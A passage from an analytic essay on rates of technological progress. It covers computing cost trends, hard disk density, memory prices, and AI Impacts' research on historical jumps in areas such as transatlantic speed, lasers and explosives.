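None of these tests can show why growth sped up, because time is the only explanatory variable in the models. A better way to test the role of technology transitions would be to check whether the corners fall near them, which Nagy and colleagues did not do. For example, we'd look for a corner in storage around the time magnetic tape replaced punched cards, and in bandwidth around the time optical cable replaced coaxial cable.

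They offer a possible explanation for the curve's shape. They assume that an innovation has many independent requirements and arrives when the last of them is complete, that its unit cost depends only on the probability that it would have arrived by then, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. With enough requirements, the arrival time follows one of three standard extreme-value distributions, and each produces a different value of λ. A negative λ corresponds to a distribution with a latest possible date, which is also when the hyperbola reaches infinity. This derivation shows that a process of invention could produce the formula, but they did not test the assumptions. Replacing one technology with another plays no special part in the derivation.

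Time may not be the right variable. According to MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*, Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and others later found that Moore's law, in which technology improves with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows, fitted past data about equally well.

The choice of curve matters much more for the future than for the past. In the invented example above, the hyperbola gives a gain of about 166,000 times from 2000 to 2020. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 level, the gain would have been about 8,400 times. Magee gives a real example in which a plausible S-curve, fitted to Moore's original data, levels off below 10,000, but the actual figure had reached about a billion by the time of his talk.

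Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argue that when a hyperbola fits a trend well, the trend must break before the date when the curve reaches infinity. Their example is a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who found that a hyperbola fitted human population growth very well and calculated that the curve would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Falling fertility broke the trend long before that date. The estimated dates for the six technology series were too uncertain to be useful.

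Later data on the cost of computing don't support continued acceleration. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014) added newer processors to Koh and Magee's data and found that computing per dollar was still growing exponentially. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

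## Computing trends that sped up, slowed or stopped

The long series from Nordhaus, Koomey and Nagy describe whole machines, or a succession of devices that performed one task. Trends for the parts inside a computer are shorter but have better data, and several have changed pace sharply since 1990.

### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

The first IBM personal computer, in 1981, ran at about 5 million cycles a second. Fast processors reached 2 billion by 2000, so clock speed doubled about every 2.2 years. Heat, rather than a technology transition, ended this exponential growth in 2004, a change that Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber describe in their 2014 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

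A transistor uses energy each time it switches, in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Under Dennard scaling, engineers cut a transistor's dimensions and voltage by about 30% each generation. Capacitance fell to 0.7 of its earlier value and the squared voltage to 0.49, so each switch took about 0.34 times as much energy. The smaller transistor could also switch 1.4 times as often, so its power use halved, as did its area. A square millimetre of the new chip therefore gave off no more heat than before, although it held twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster.

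This worked only while the voltage could keep falling. By about 2004, leakage current kept engineers from lowering the voltage in step with transistor size. At a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value with each generation. If the clock speed keeps rising, the heat per square millimetre doubles each generation, and even at a fixed clock speed it rises by about 40%.

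Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but held clock speeds roughly level. They used the extra transistors to add cores, each a processor in its own right, and the number of transistors per chip continued to grow exponentially.

Extra cores only partly make up for a stalled clock, because some steps in a program have to wait for others. If a fraction *s* of the work must run in sequence, *n* cores make the program faster by a factor of

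1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*)

Amdahl's law limits how much extra cores can speed up a program with sequential work. When a tenth of the work is sequential, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

The effect is visible in the SPEC benchmarks that Coyle and Hampton analysed. SPEC publishes a "speed" score, based on the time a machine takes to finish one task, and a "rate" score, based on how many tasks it completes in a given time. Speed scores improved more slowly after about 2005, when Dennard scaling ended, but rate scores kept their earlier pace until about 2015.

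### The cost of computing since 2000

Nordhaus's data end in 2006, so Coyle and Hampton extended his approach to 2022. They matched SPEC scores to inflation-adjusted processor prices and fitted a trend line whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. They report base-10 logarithms, which the table converts to yearly falls in cost. Integer tests use whole numbers, and floating-point tests use numbers with fractional parts, as most scientific programs do.

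| Measure | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Integer, speed | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Floating point, rate | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Floating point, speed | 30% | 17% | rose 15% |
| Average of the four | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Official US chip price index | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The rate scores for 2000–05 match Nordhaus's last period well, although he priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced only processors. His logarithmic rate of 60.8% a year means that cost fell by 46% a year. After 2005, progress slowed twice. Coyle and Hampton's regressions show that the average rate of decline roughly halved after that year, although they write in their abstract that the decline did not slow before the mid-2010s. The change is statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks.

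Muehlhauser and Rieber's finding that computing per dollar was still growing exponentially in 2014 need not contradict this, since a steady 19% annual fall in the price of computing is also exponential.

The figures after 2015 are less certain. The average of 3% depends heavily on the floating-point speed test, where cost went up. Without that test, cost fell by about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing raised the price of processors that do well on the test, and that shortages during the pandemic raised it further. SPEC mostly covers powerful servers, so costs for phones and home computers may have changed at a different rate.

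The measured improvement from 2000 to 2022 depends more on the choice of test than on the exact date of the slowdown. Computing per dollar improved about 530-fold on the integer rate test but only 22-fold on the integer speed test.

### Faster price falls in the mid-1990s

Chip prices began to fall much faster a decade before Dennard scaling ended. In *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson dates the change to 1994 and 1995 and reports that the decline for microprocessors reached more than 90% a year. He seems to use logarithmic rates, in which case the price of a chip of a given quality fell by about 60% in a year.

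Jorgenson attributes the change to competition, which pushed the industry from a new generation of chips every three years to one every two. If each generation brings the same gain, the shorter cycle raises the logarithmic growth rate by half, for example from 23% to 35% a year if each generation brings a doubling. The rate would then have changed without any change in the basic technology. Jorgenson thought the faster pace might be temporary.

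The measured size of the change depends on the price index. To measure progress, statisticians have to separate price cuts from improvements in the chips, either by comparing the price of the same product at two dates or by estimating what buyers pay for features such as speed. The official US producer price index did not hold quality constant before 1997, so it missed both the rapid fall in prices and its acceleration. The acceleration appears in a separate index by Bruce Grimm of the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Coyle and Hampton cite later work by Byrne and colleagues, who measured chip output by counting transistors and found a milder boom in the 1990s than the official figures show.

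In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing fell slightly more slowly after 1995 than in the decade before. Competition can lower chip prices by reducing profit margins, but this is a one-off gain because margins can't shrink forever. The shorter product cycle probably did speed up progress in chips, but by less than the 90% rate suggests.

### Hard disks and new read heads

Hard disks are the best test within computing of whether a new method speeds up progress. They store bits as small magnetised regions on spinning platters, and the standard measure of progress is density, the number of bits per square inch. Smaller regions are harder to read because their magnetic fields are weaker.

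Early disk heads read a bit from the small voltage it induced in a coil. Magnetoresistive (MR) heads use a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, which gives a stronger signal. Giant-magnetoresistive (GMR) heads make the change in resistance larger by using extremely thin alternating layers of magnetic and non-magnetic material. The move from induction to resistance changed the technology for reading data, but the disk drive kept its basic design.

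The Computer History Museum's *2014*, an entry in its history of storage, reports that storage density grew quickly at first and then more slowly. *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) plots IBM's disks for the period that followed and marks when each new head arrived. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) gives the later figures. The table shows growth as an ordinary yearly percentage.

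| Period | Density growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–71 | 50% | 1.7 years | Computer History Museum |
| 1971 to about 1991 | 25% | 3.1 years | Computer History Museum |
| 1991–97, MR heads | 60% | 1.5 years | Grochowski and Halem |
| 1997 to about 2003, GMR heads | 100% | 1 year | Grochowski and Halem |
| 2003–11 | 39% | 2.1 years | Fontana and colleagues |
| 2008–16 | 14% | 5.3 years | Fontana and colleagues |
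| 2013–16 | 7% | 10 years | Fontana and colleagues |

Density growth more than doubled around the time of the first new head and rose again after the second. People noticed these changes at the time, so the breaks are not just a result of analysts later searching for the best date. In April 1995, Physics Today (1995) reported steady density growth of 27% a year for the past decade and at least 40% since about 1990. Two months later, APS News' *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage* (1995) reported 60% a year for the past few years. By 2001, White reported growth of over 100% a year, the highest rate in the history of the disk drive.

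MR drives brought faster growth in density after their introduction, but no visible jump at the start. The Computer History Museum's *1990* gives 107 million bits per square inch for the first one, which IBM shipped that year, and 132 million for its 1991 successor. This 23% gain was about the old yearly rate. Over seven years, growth of 60% a year multiplies density by about 27, compared with less than 5 at 25% a year.

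It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the heads. Grochowski and Halem also list finer write heads, better disk coatings, heads that fly closer to the platter and improved signal processing. Engineers introduced all of these during the same period, and nobody has separated their effects. The change also looks more dramatic because it followed slow decades, whereas density had already grown by 50% a year in the 1950s and 1960s. Still, Korzekwa's pattern of faster progress after a major advance fits disk density in the 1990s better than it fits any other series in computing hardware.

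The acceleration lasted little more than a decade. In 2000, Thompson and Best, both at IBM, predicted that growth would slow substantially once drives held 10 to 100 times as much data per square inch as they did then. Each bit covers many magnetic grains, so smaller bits need smaller grains. Ordinary heat can flip a grain less than about ten nanometres across and erase the data. In the mid-2000s, manufacturers switched to perpendicular recording, which stands the magnetised regions upright in the platter, but growth still averaged only 39% a year from 2003 to 2011.

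Many people expected the fast progress to continue. In 2005, the subheading of Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* described the progress of processors as "a snail's pace" compared with that of disks, although the yearly doubling had already ended.

### Disk prices, floods and heat-assisted recording

Disk prices also broke from their trend, at first seemingly because of floods in Thailand. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, the cost per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when the floods destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat.

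The storage engineer David Rosenthal had predicted a slowdown before the floods. On DSHR's Blog (2013), he disagreed with the many people in the industry who expected cost per byte to fall at its old pace again once the factories recovered. He noted that gains in density accounted for about three quarters of the past fall in cost, so if density grew more slowly, cost would have to fall more slowly too.

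Fontana and colleagues' figures support him. The cost per gigabyte fell by 39% a year from 2008 to 2010, stayed at about 10 cents until 2012, and then fell by 21% a year until 2016. The floods caused the pause, but they can't explain why prices fell at roughly half the old pace for years afterwards.

Even that pace was faster than density gains alone would have allowed. From 2013 to 2016, density grew by 7% a year while cost fell by 18%. Fontana and colleagues attribute the gap to competition or to the low cost of such modest density gains. Manufacturers also raised capacity from 4 to 10 terabytes per drive partly by fitting seven or eight platters instead of four. They continued this way between 2016 and 2021, when, according to Tom's Hardware, capacity doubled from 10 to 20 terabytes while density stayed near 1.1 trillion bits per square inch. A drive has room for a limited number of platters,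 so adding more could not replace progress in density for long.

A new method, heat-assisted magnetic recording, has since restarted growth. A laser in the head briefly warms a tiny spot on the platter, making it easier to magnetise. Engineers can therefore use a material with smaller grains that holds its magnetisation more firmly. Seagate released its Mozaic 3+ drives in 2024 and the Mozaic 4+ in 2026, according to Maruccia in *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB*. TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for Mozaic 5+ drives.

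The number in each name is the minimum capacity of a platter in terabytes. Going from three to five in a little under four years is growth of about 14% a year. Heat-assisted recording has therefore brought disks out of near-stagnation, but growth so far is about a quarter of the rate that followed MR heads. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) described an industry roadmap in which new recording methods would raise density by 30% a year and make 100-terabyte drives possible by 2025. In 2026 the largest heat-assisted drives hold 44 terabytes.

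### Memory

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that DRAM capacity per dollar grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then slowed. In a computer architecture textbook they quote, Hennessy and Patterson report that the capacity of each chip quadrupled every three years for 20 years, a doubling time of 1.5 years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once. Hennessy and Patterson blame the slowdown on the difficulty of manufacturing ever smaller memory cells.

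The price decline slowed earlier for SRAM, the faster and more expensive memory inside processors. Its price fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 and less steeply after that. In both cases, the slowdown came while manufacturers were refining the same kind of memory cell.

DRAM prices rose sharply in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) gives an average of $1.90 per gigabit for the third quarter, compared with 20 to 30 cents in the past. The contract price of one common 16-gigabit chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. If the price per bit halved every four years, in line with capacity growth from 2006 to 2010, the chip would take about ten years to return to its October 2025 price.

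Prices rose because demand for memory from AI data centres far exceeded supply, not because the chips got worse. Shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4%, while revenue rose by 369%. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects further but smaller price increases, of 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 0% to 5% in each of the last two quarters of that year.

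Memory prices normally swing in both directions. Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half in its 2023 financial year and rose by about 180% in 2026, according to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026). A growth rate calculated from a glut to a shortage mostly reflects market conditions. Disk prices have the same problem in a milder form. Seagate is earning more and more per terabyte even as each platter holds more data, according to Mellor's *Seagate HAMRing customers* (2026). Forecasters should therefore check a physical measure such as density alongside the price to learn what a new technology has done.

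### Steady totals from unsteady parts

Coyle and Hampton's study also contains the clearest example of a broad measure that hides changes in its parts. Their index combines ordinary processors with graphics processors, which run many simple calculations at once. Nobody knows exactly how much of the world's computing moved from one to the other, so they tried three assumptions about graphics processors' share of the index. The table again gives ordinary yearly falls in cost.

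| Index | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors alone | 19% | 3% |
| Graphics processors alone | 28% | 17% |
| Combined, graphics share reaches 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Combined, share follows the Top500 list of supercomputers | 21% | 13% |
| Combined, graphics share reaches 50% | 19% | 17% |

If the kind of processor whose cost was falling faster is given the largest share of the combined index, the cost of computing fell almost as fast after 2015 as before. Progress slowed in both kinds of processor, but the index stayed steady because it gave more and more weight to the faster-improving kind. If that kind is given the smallest share, progress nearly stopped in the same data. Whether the long trend continued after 2015 therefore depends partly on who is computing and what they are computing.

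Engineers similarly turned to another source of improvement when one ran out by adding cores to processors after 2004 and platters to disk drives. The trend in a measure that included both sources changed less than the trend in either one. The speed scores show that engineers don't always find a replacement, so a smooth overall trend is weak evidence that it will stay smooth when the next source stalls.

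Rapid improvement in one part of a computer is diluted in the same way. Disk capacity grew by 60% to 100% a year in the 1990s, but Grochowski and Halem found that the number of read and write operations a drive could perform each second grew by only about 25% a year, because the drive still had to move its head and wait for the platter to turn. Similarly, the processor made up only 27% of the price of Nordhaus's 2005 Dell, so a new technology that made the processor free would have been worth less than a year of progress at the pace of the time.

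## Other fields where a new method sped up progress

Korzekwa bases his claim that progress often speeds up after a major advance mainly on four examples from outside computing: Atlantic crossings, telecommunications, artificial light and explosives. The table gives his figures as doubling times. The entries for aircraft and explosives are converted from the total gains he gives over a period.

| Measure | New method | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
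|---|---|---|---|
| Speed across the Atlantic | Steamships | about 300 years | about 50 years |
| Speed across the Atlantic | Aircraft | about 50 years | under 20 years |
| Data rate times distance | Optical fibre | 6 years | 2 years |
| Highest light intensity | Lasers | about 10 years | 6 months |
| Energy per mass of explosive | Nuclear weapons | about 380 years | about 1.5 years |

In every row, the doubling time fell by more than half. But most of these fields had been improving very slowly. Sailing ships and chemical explosives gained about 0.2% a year, whereas the cost of computing was halving about every year and a half when transistors arrived. Even with fibre, telecommunications took two years to double, so it still improved more slowly than computing had in the 1950s. The closest parallel within computing is the 1940s, when progress sped up as electronic machines replaced calculators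 that had hardly improved for decades.

### Crossing the Atlantic

AI Impacts collected the fastest recorded passenger crossings of the Atlantic since Columbus. The best data cover 1841 to 1909, when shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. The steamship Oregon averaged 18.6 knots in 1884. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the 1909 record at about 26 knots (30 miles an hour). At that rate of improvement, speed doubles about every 51 years, which matches Korzekwa's figure for steam.

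His figure for sailing ships rests on much less evidence. For the three and a half centuries before 1841, AI Impacts relied on a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages. Only three set records, and those were so much faster than the rest that the researchers suspected errors or unusual ships. There is little doubt that progress was slow, though. Columbus's second voyage averaged 5.8 knots in 1493, and the speed record had only tripled by 1884, even with more than four decades of steam.

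Steamships made Atlantic crossing speeds improve faster, but they didn't bring an immediate jump. The first ship to cross under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. Aircraft brought both an immediate jump and faster improvement. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop at an average of 106 knots, four times the speed of the best liner. The record reached 288 knots in 1945, and an SR-71 spy plane raised it to 1,569 knots in 1974. From 1919 to 1974 the record doubled about every 14 years, somewhat faster than Korzekwa's figure.

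AI Impacts counts the 1919 flight as a jump of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. With steam's doubling time of 50 years, a fourfold gain would be worth 100 years, or 90 after subtracting the decade since the last liner's record. The 351-year figure must therefore come from a slower estimate of past progress. The flight was far ahead of the trend either way, but whether it counts as a large jump or a moderate one depends on which estimate is used.

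The jump is also partly due to the measure, which counts only aircraft that crossed the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, but early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aircraft gained speed and range for 16 years before one could fly that far, so all of that improvement entered the record at once.

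In 1957, the first intercontinental missile brought another jump in the speed of ocean crossings. An unpowered projectile has to leave at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the missile was bound to be much faster than any plane. Grace points out that anyone who tracked rocket speeds separately could have forecast this jump.

### Optical fibre

Engineers often rate a communication line by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance the signal can travel before a repeater has to restore it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) estimates that this product grew by about 11% a year around the time of coaxial cables, the copper lines that preceded fibre. That gives a doubling time of 6.6 years, close to Korzekwa's six. The page has no growth rate for fibre to compare with his two-year doubling time.

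Fibre started with a small lead over coaxial cable. The most advanced coaxial system, from 1975, carried 274 megabits a second with repeaters about a kilometre apart. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits a second, but its repeaters could be ten kilometres apart. Measured by capacity multiplied by repeater spacing, fibre was 1.6 times as good, equivalent to less than five years of progress at the old rate.

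Whether fibre changed the rate of progress depends on which curve is fitted to the data. If progress followed one exponential until fibre arrived and a steeper one afterwards, the doubling time fell sharply, and fibre also brought a jump equal to 27 years of progress at the earlier rate. But a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, fits the data from 1840 to 2015 well. On that curve, no jump exceeds ten years, and fibre continued an acceleration that had begun with the telegraph. AI Impacts prefers the double exponential, and Korzekwa says in a footnote that he isn't sure how to treat the case.

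Nagy and colleagues' series for bandwidth in kilobits per second also suggests this, since it slightly favoured a smooth curve over one with a break.

Transatlantic cable capacity also shows little sign of a break when cable companies switched from copper to fibre in the 1980s. AI Impacts treats total capacity from 1956 to 2018 as one exponential trend and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. Growth sped up between 1996 and 2001, long after the first fibre cables, and capacity then stagnated for about 15 years. The researchers suspect that heavy investment during the dot-com boom caused both.

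These data need some caution because AI Impacts added a notice in January 2023 that the page contains uncorrected errors, though it doubts that they affect the conclusion about jumps. Korzekwa's two doubling times also make fibre look like a stronger example than it is. Fibre clearly kept progress rapid, but it may not have changed the trend.

### Light intensity and the laser

Light intensity is power per unit area. For most of history, the most intense light people could make was focused sunlight, and focusing can't make sunlight more intense than it is at the sun's surface. Until the laser, only a source hotter than the sun could exceed that limit. A laser amplifies light, so the temperature of its source doesn't limit the intensity of its beam.

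Scientists on the Manhattan Project developed the argon flash in 1943 for high-speed photography, and it was the last big advance in hot light sources. An explosive sends a shock through argon gas and heats it to about 25,000 kelvin, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for earlier sources. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* counts this as roughly 1,000 years of progress at the old rate, although Grace thinks the earlier data are too unclear to call it a robust jump. Hot sources then barely improved for 60 years, so the argon flash by itself was a jump in level.

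Lasers, by contrast, show the clearest change in rate among Korzekwa's examples. The first laser, in 1960, was too dim to photograph for publication, but intensity then doubled every four months for 15 years, according to AI Impacts. Korzekwa's post gives a doubling time of six months, although he also collected the data for the AI Impacts page. Either rate is at least 20 times his figure for the years before 1945.

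The early pace did not last. AI Impacts gives an average doubling time of one year over the roughly five decades after the first laser, or about 50 doublings. If 45 of them came in the first 15 years, only five were left for the next 35, about one every seven years. With Korzekwa's slower figure, the first 15 years had 30 doublings and the later pace was one every 21 months. On either figure, a forecaster in 1975 who expected the early rate to continue would have been badly wrong.

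Some of the other figures are also unreliable. AI Impacts gives average growth of 190% a year from 1943 to 2008, which would multiply intensity by 2.9 each year and by 30 orders of magnitude over the whole period. But the same page lists the best lasers as only 16 orders of magnitude above the argon flash. Grace gives 90% a year for this period, or about 18 orders of magnitude. The higher figure probably comes from misreading a growth factor of 1.9 as growth of 190%.

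The rate before the laser is uncertain too. AI Impacts' averages imply that intensity doubled only every 20 to 35 years between the isolation of magnesium, which burns very brightly, in 1808 and the argon flash in 1943. Korzekwa's figure of ten years may be based on a dimmer starting lamp. He inferred many of the intensities from indirect information, and no other researcher checked them. The basic finding still holds, because errors of this size are small compared with a gain of 16 orders of magnitude.

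The laser doesn't count as a jump partly because it came after a period of fast progress. AI Impacts' researchers compared it with the steep trend between a 1936 arc lamp and the 1943 argon flash, not with the centuries of slow progress before them.

### Explosives

Engineers compare explosives by the mass of TNT that would match one kilogram of each material. According to Grace, this number rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 with the plutonium bomb of 1945. The last increase was more than 2,000-fold because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that it equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

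Korzekwa adds that by 1960 some nuclear weapons released 1,000 times as much energy for their mass as the first one. If so, the energy explosives released for their mass jumped with the first bomb and then also grew faster than before. Part of the later gain came from another new method, the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light nuclei as well as splitting heavy ones. The AI Impacts data on energy per mass end with the first bombs, so they can't be used to check how fast nuclear weapons improved afterwards.

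### AI Impacts' search for jumps

All four examples come from AI Impacts' study of sudden progress. The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions from friends, readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, and a cash bounty. They also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They dropped many candidates because they couldn't find a measure with enough data. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, although Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 in one place.

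For every new record, they calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. A past trend can be so noisy or sparse that no single line through it deserves much confidence, and then even a big departure isn't very surprising. One researcher therefore judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and the study calls those jumps robust. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century:

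| Year | Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
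| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Energy per mass | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five other events, including the construction of the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps that put some measure between ten and 100 years ahead of its trend. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead, but only where the trend was unclear.

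Several of the ten were not technology transitions. The Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades. The Paris Gun was a conventional cannon designed for range at the expense of accuracy and payload, and the German army used it to frighten Parisians. Korzekwa excludes most records for ships and buildings from his definition of a major advance because they mainly needed someone willing to pay for something big.

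The size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed trend. Korzekwa (2020) uses the George Washington Bridge as an example in *Description vs simulated prediction*. The record span for suspension bridges rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year, and the new bridge then added more than 500 metres. At that steady rate, the gain would have taken over 130 years. If the earlier growth is treated as exponential, at 1.1% a year, the bridge was only about 54 years early.

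The results for ship size depend even more on which trend we expect to continue. The Royal Navy's largest ships grew roughly along a hyperbola, and Grace found that if we expect the hyperbola to continue, all the jumps in the navy's series disappear. The Great Eastern's lead over the trend shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

### Growth rates after a jump

Korzekwa's claim is about growth rates, which the study was not designed to measure and Grace examined only briefly. She found at least one fairly sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She argues that if the relationship is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress, but she says someone should check the pattern before relying on it.

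AI Impacts gives figures for several of these changes:

| Measure | Around the time of | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years |
| Highest temperature of superconduction | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
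| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, a jet aircraft | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that could superconduct at around 30 kelvin, about the maximum that the accepted theory seemed to allow. This was only slightly warmer than earlier materials, but it led researchers to a family of similar ceramics, which took the record above 90 kelvin in 1987 and to about 125 by 1988. The most important discovery was therefore the first ceramic, even though later ones raised the record much more.

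A faster rate of progress doesn't always last. At 164 mph a year, the land speed record would have risen by more than 1,600 mph in ten years. That is over twice the speed of sound, and no car has come near it. The pyramids are a much older example. After Djoser's, Egyptian builders broke the height record four more times in about a century and reached 146.5 metres, which nobody exceeded for nearly 4,000 years.

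Part of the link between jumps and rate changes comes from gaps in the data. Suppose a measure has been growing by 1% a year and speeds up to 10% a year, but the next known record comes 20 years later. The gain equals 200 years of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts' method gives a jump of 180 years even though nothing sudden happened. When records are far apart, we should expect jumps and rate changes to appear together whether or not one causes the other.

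### Famous advances without a jump

Penicillin is the best-known case of a new method causing no jump. The researchers found no jump of more than ten years' progress in American cases of syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses, or in deaths from it. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked, and penicillin doesn't appear to have been much more effective than that drug was for patients who took it.

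Penicillin's advantage was that it was far less unpleasant than earlier syphilis treatments, so patients were more likely to accept it. A measure that included suffering and inconvenience might show a greater change, but Grace found no ready data for one. Even in these respects, treatment had already been improving quickly. Shortly before penicillin, doctors were still using mercury and had begun deliberately infecting syphilis patients with malaria.

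Korzekwa mentions the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, as another advance that followed rapid progress. He dates it to 1920, after two other processes in 1910 and 1912, the second more than twice as good as the first. But the Environment & Society Portal dates Fritz Haber's discovery to 1910 and its first major use to 1913. On those dates, the process arrived at about the same time as the other two, so the case needs to be re-examined before it can support either side.

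Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton, was also a smaller advance than its fame suggests. AI Impacts' best guess is that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker. But the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins appear to have brought much bigger gains. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's machine as after it.

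### Choosing the measure

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, asks why energy per mass should be the standard for explosives at all. If the aim is to cause explosions cheaply, energy per dollar is a better measure, and by that standard the atomic bomb was no clear improvement. AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, are:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
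|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, with development and factories | $111,000 |
| US plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

The figure of $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent comes from an anecdote that a nuclear bomb cost about $25 million at the time, or $335 million in 2014 money, and yielded the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear prices include more of the weapon, so the comparison probably makes conventional bombs look too cheap. AI Impacts doesn't have enough earlier prices to calculate a trend, but a large jump in energy per dollar looks unlikely.

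The cost then fell from $16,800 in 1946 to $400 in 2013, halving about every 12 years. The 2013 figure is rough, because some of the planned weapons appear to be refurbished old ones and the design yields less energy than it could. If it is roughly right, nuclear weapons became far cheaper than TNT had been, even though they brought no visible gain per dollar at first. A forecaster who checked only whether the first bombs were cheaper would have missed this.

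The telegraph gives an even sharper contrast between measures of progress. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a fast ship needed about nine days to cross. For a 140-character message, the cable was a jump equal to more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the ship was still faster for texts longer than about 1,400 words. On the combined measure of data rate and distance, telecommunications progressed smoothly from the 1840s onwards.

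The objection also applies here that anyone free to choose the measure can find any pattern. It is a good objection to the claim that every technology is smooth on *some* measure, since no evidence could refute that claim, but not to a claim about a measure chosen in advance for a stated purpose. Different measures are legitimate for different purposes. A general who wants one aircraft to destroy a city cares about energy per kilogram, and on that measure the atomic bomb was an enormous jump, while a treasury that has to pay for many tons of explosive cares about energy per dollar.

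The choice of measure also matters. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and usually find plenty of small ones. The larger study offers some support. The researchers found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in the other 22. Only three trends came close to measuring overall value for cost. None of them had a jump, but their data were so poor that one could easily have gone unnoticed.

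The contrast between computing and Korzekwa's other examples may come partly from the measures used, not just the technologies. Price-performance is close to what computer buyers want, whereas few people before 1960 wanted the highest possible light intensity for its own sake. When a new method makes a measure like light intensity useful, researchers may start trying to improve it for the first time, and progress speeds up partly for that reason.

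### Why these cases don't give a general frequency

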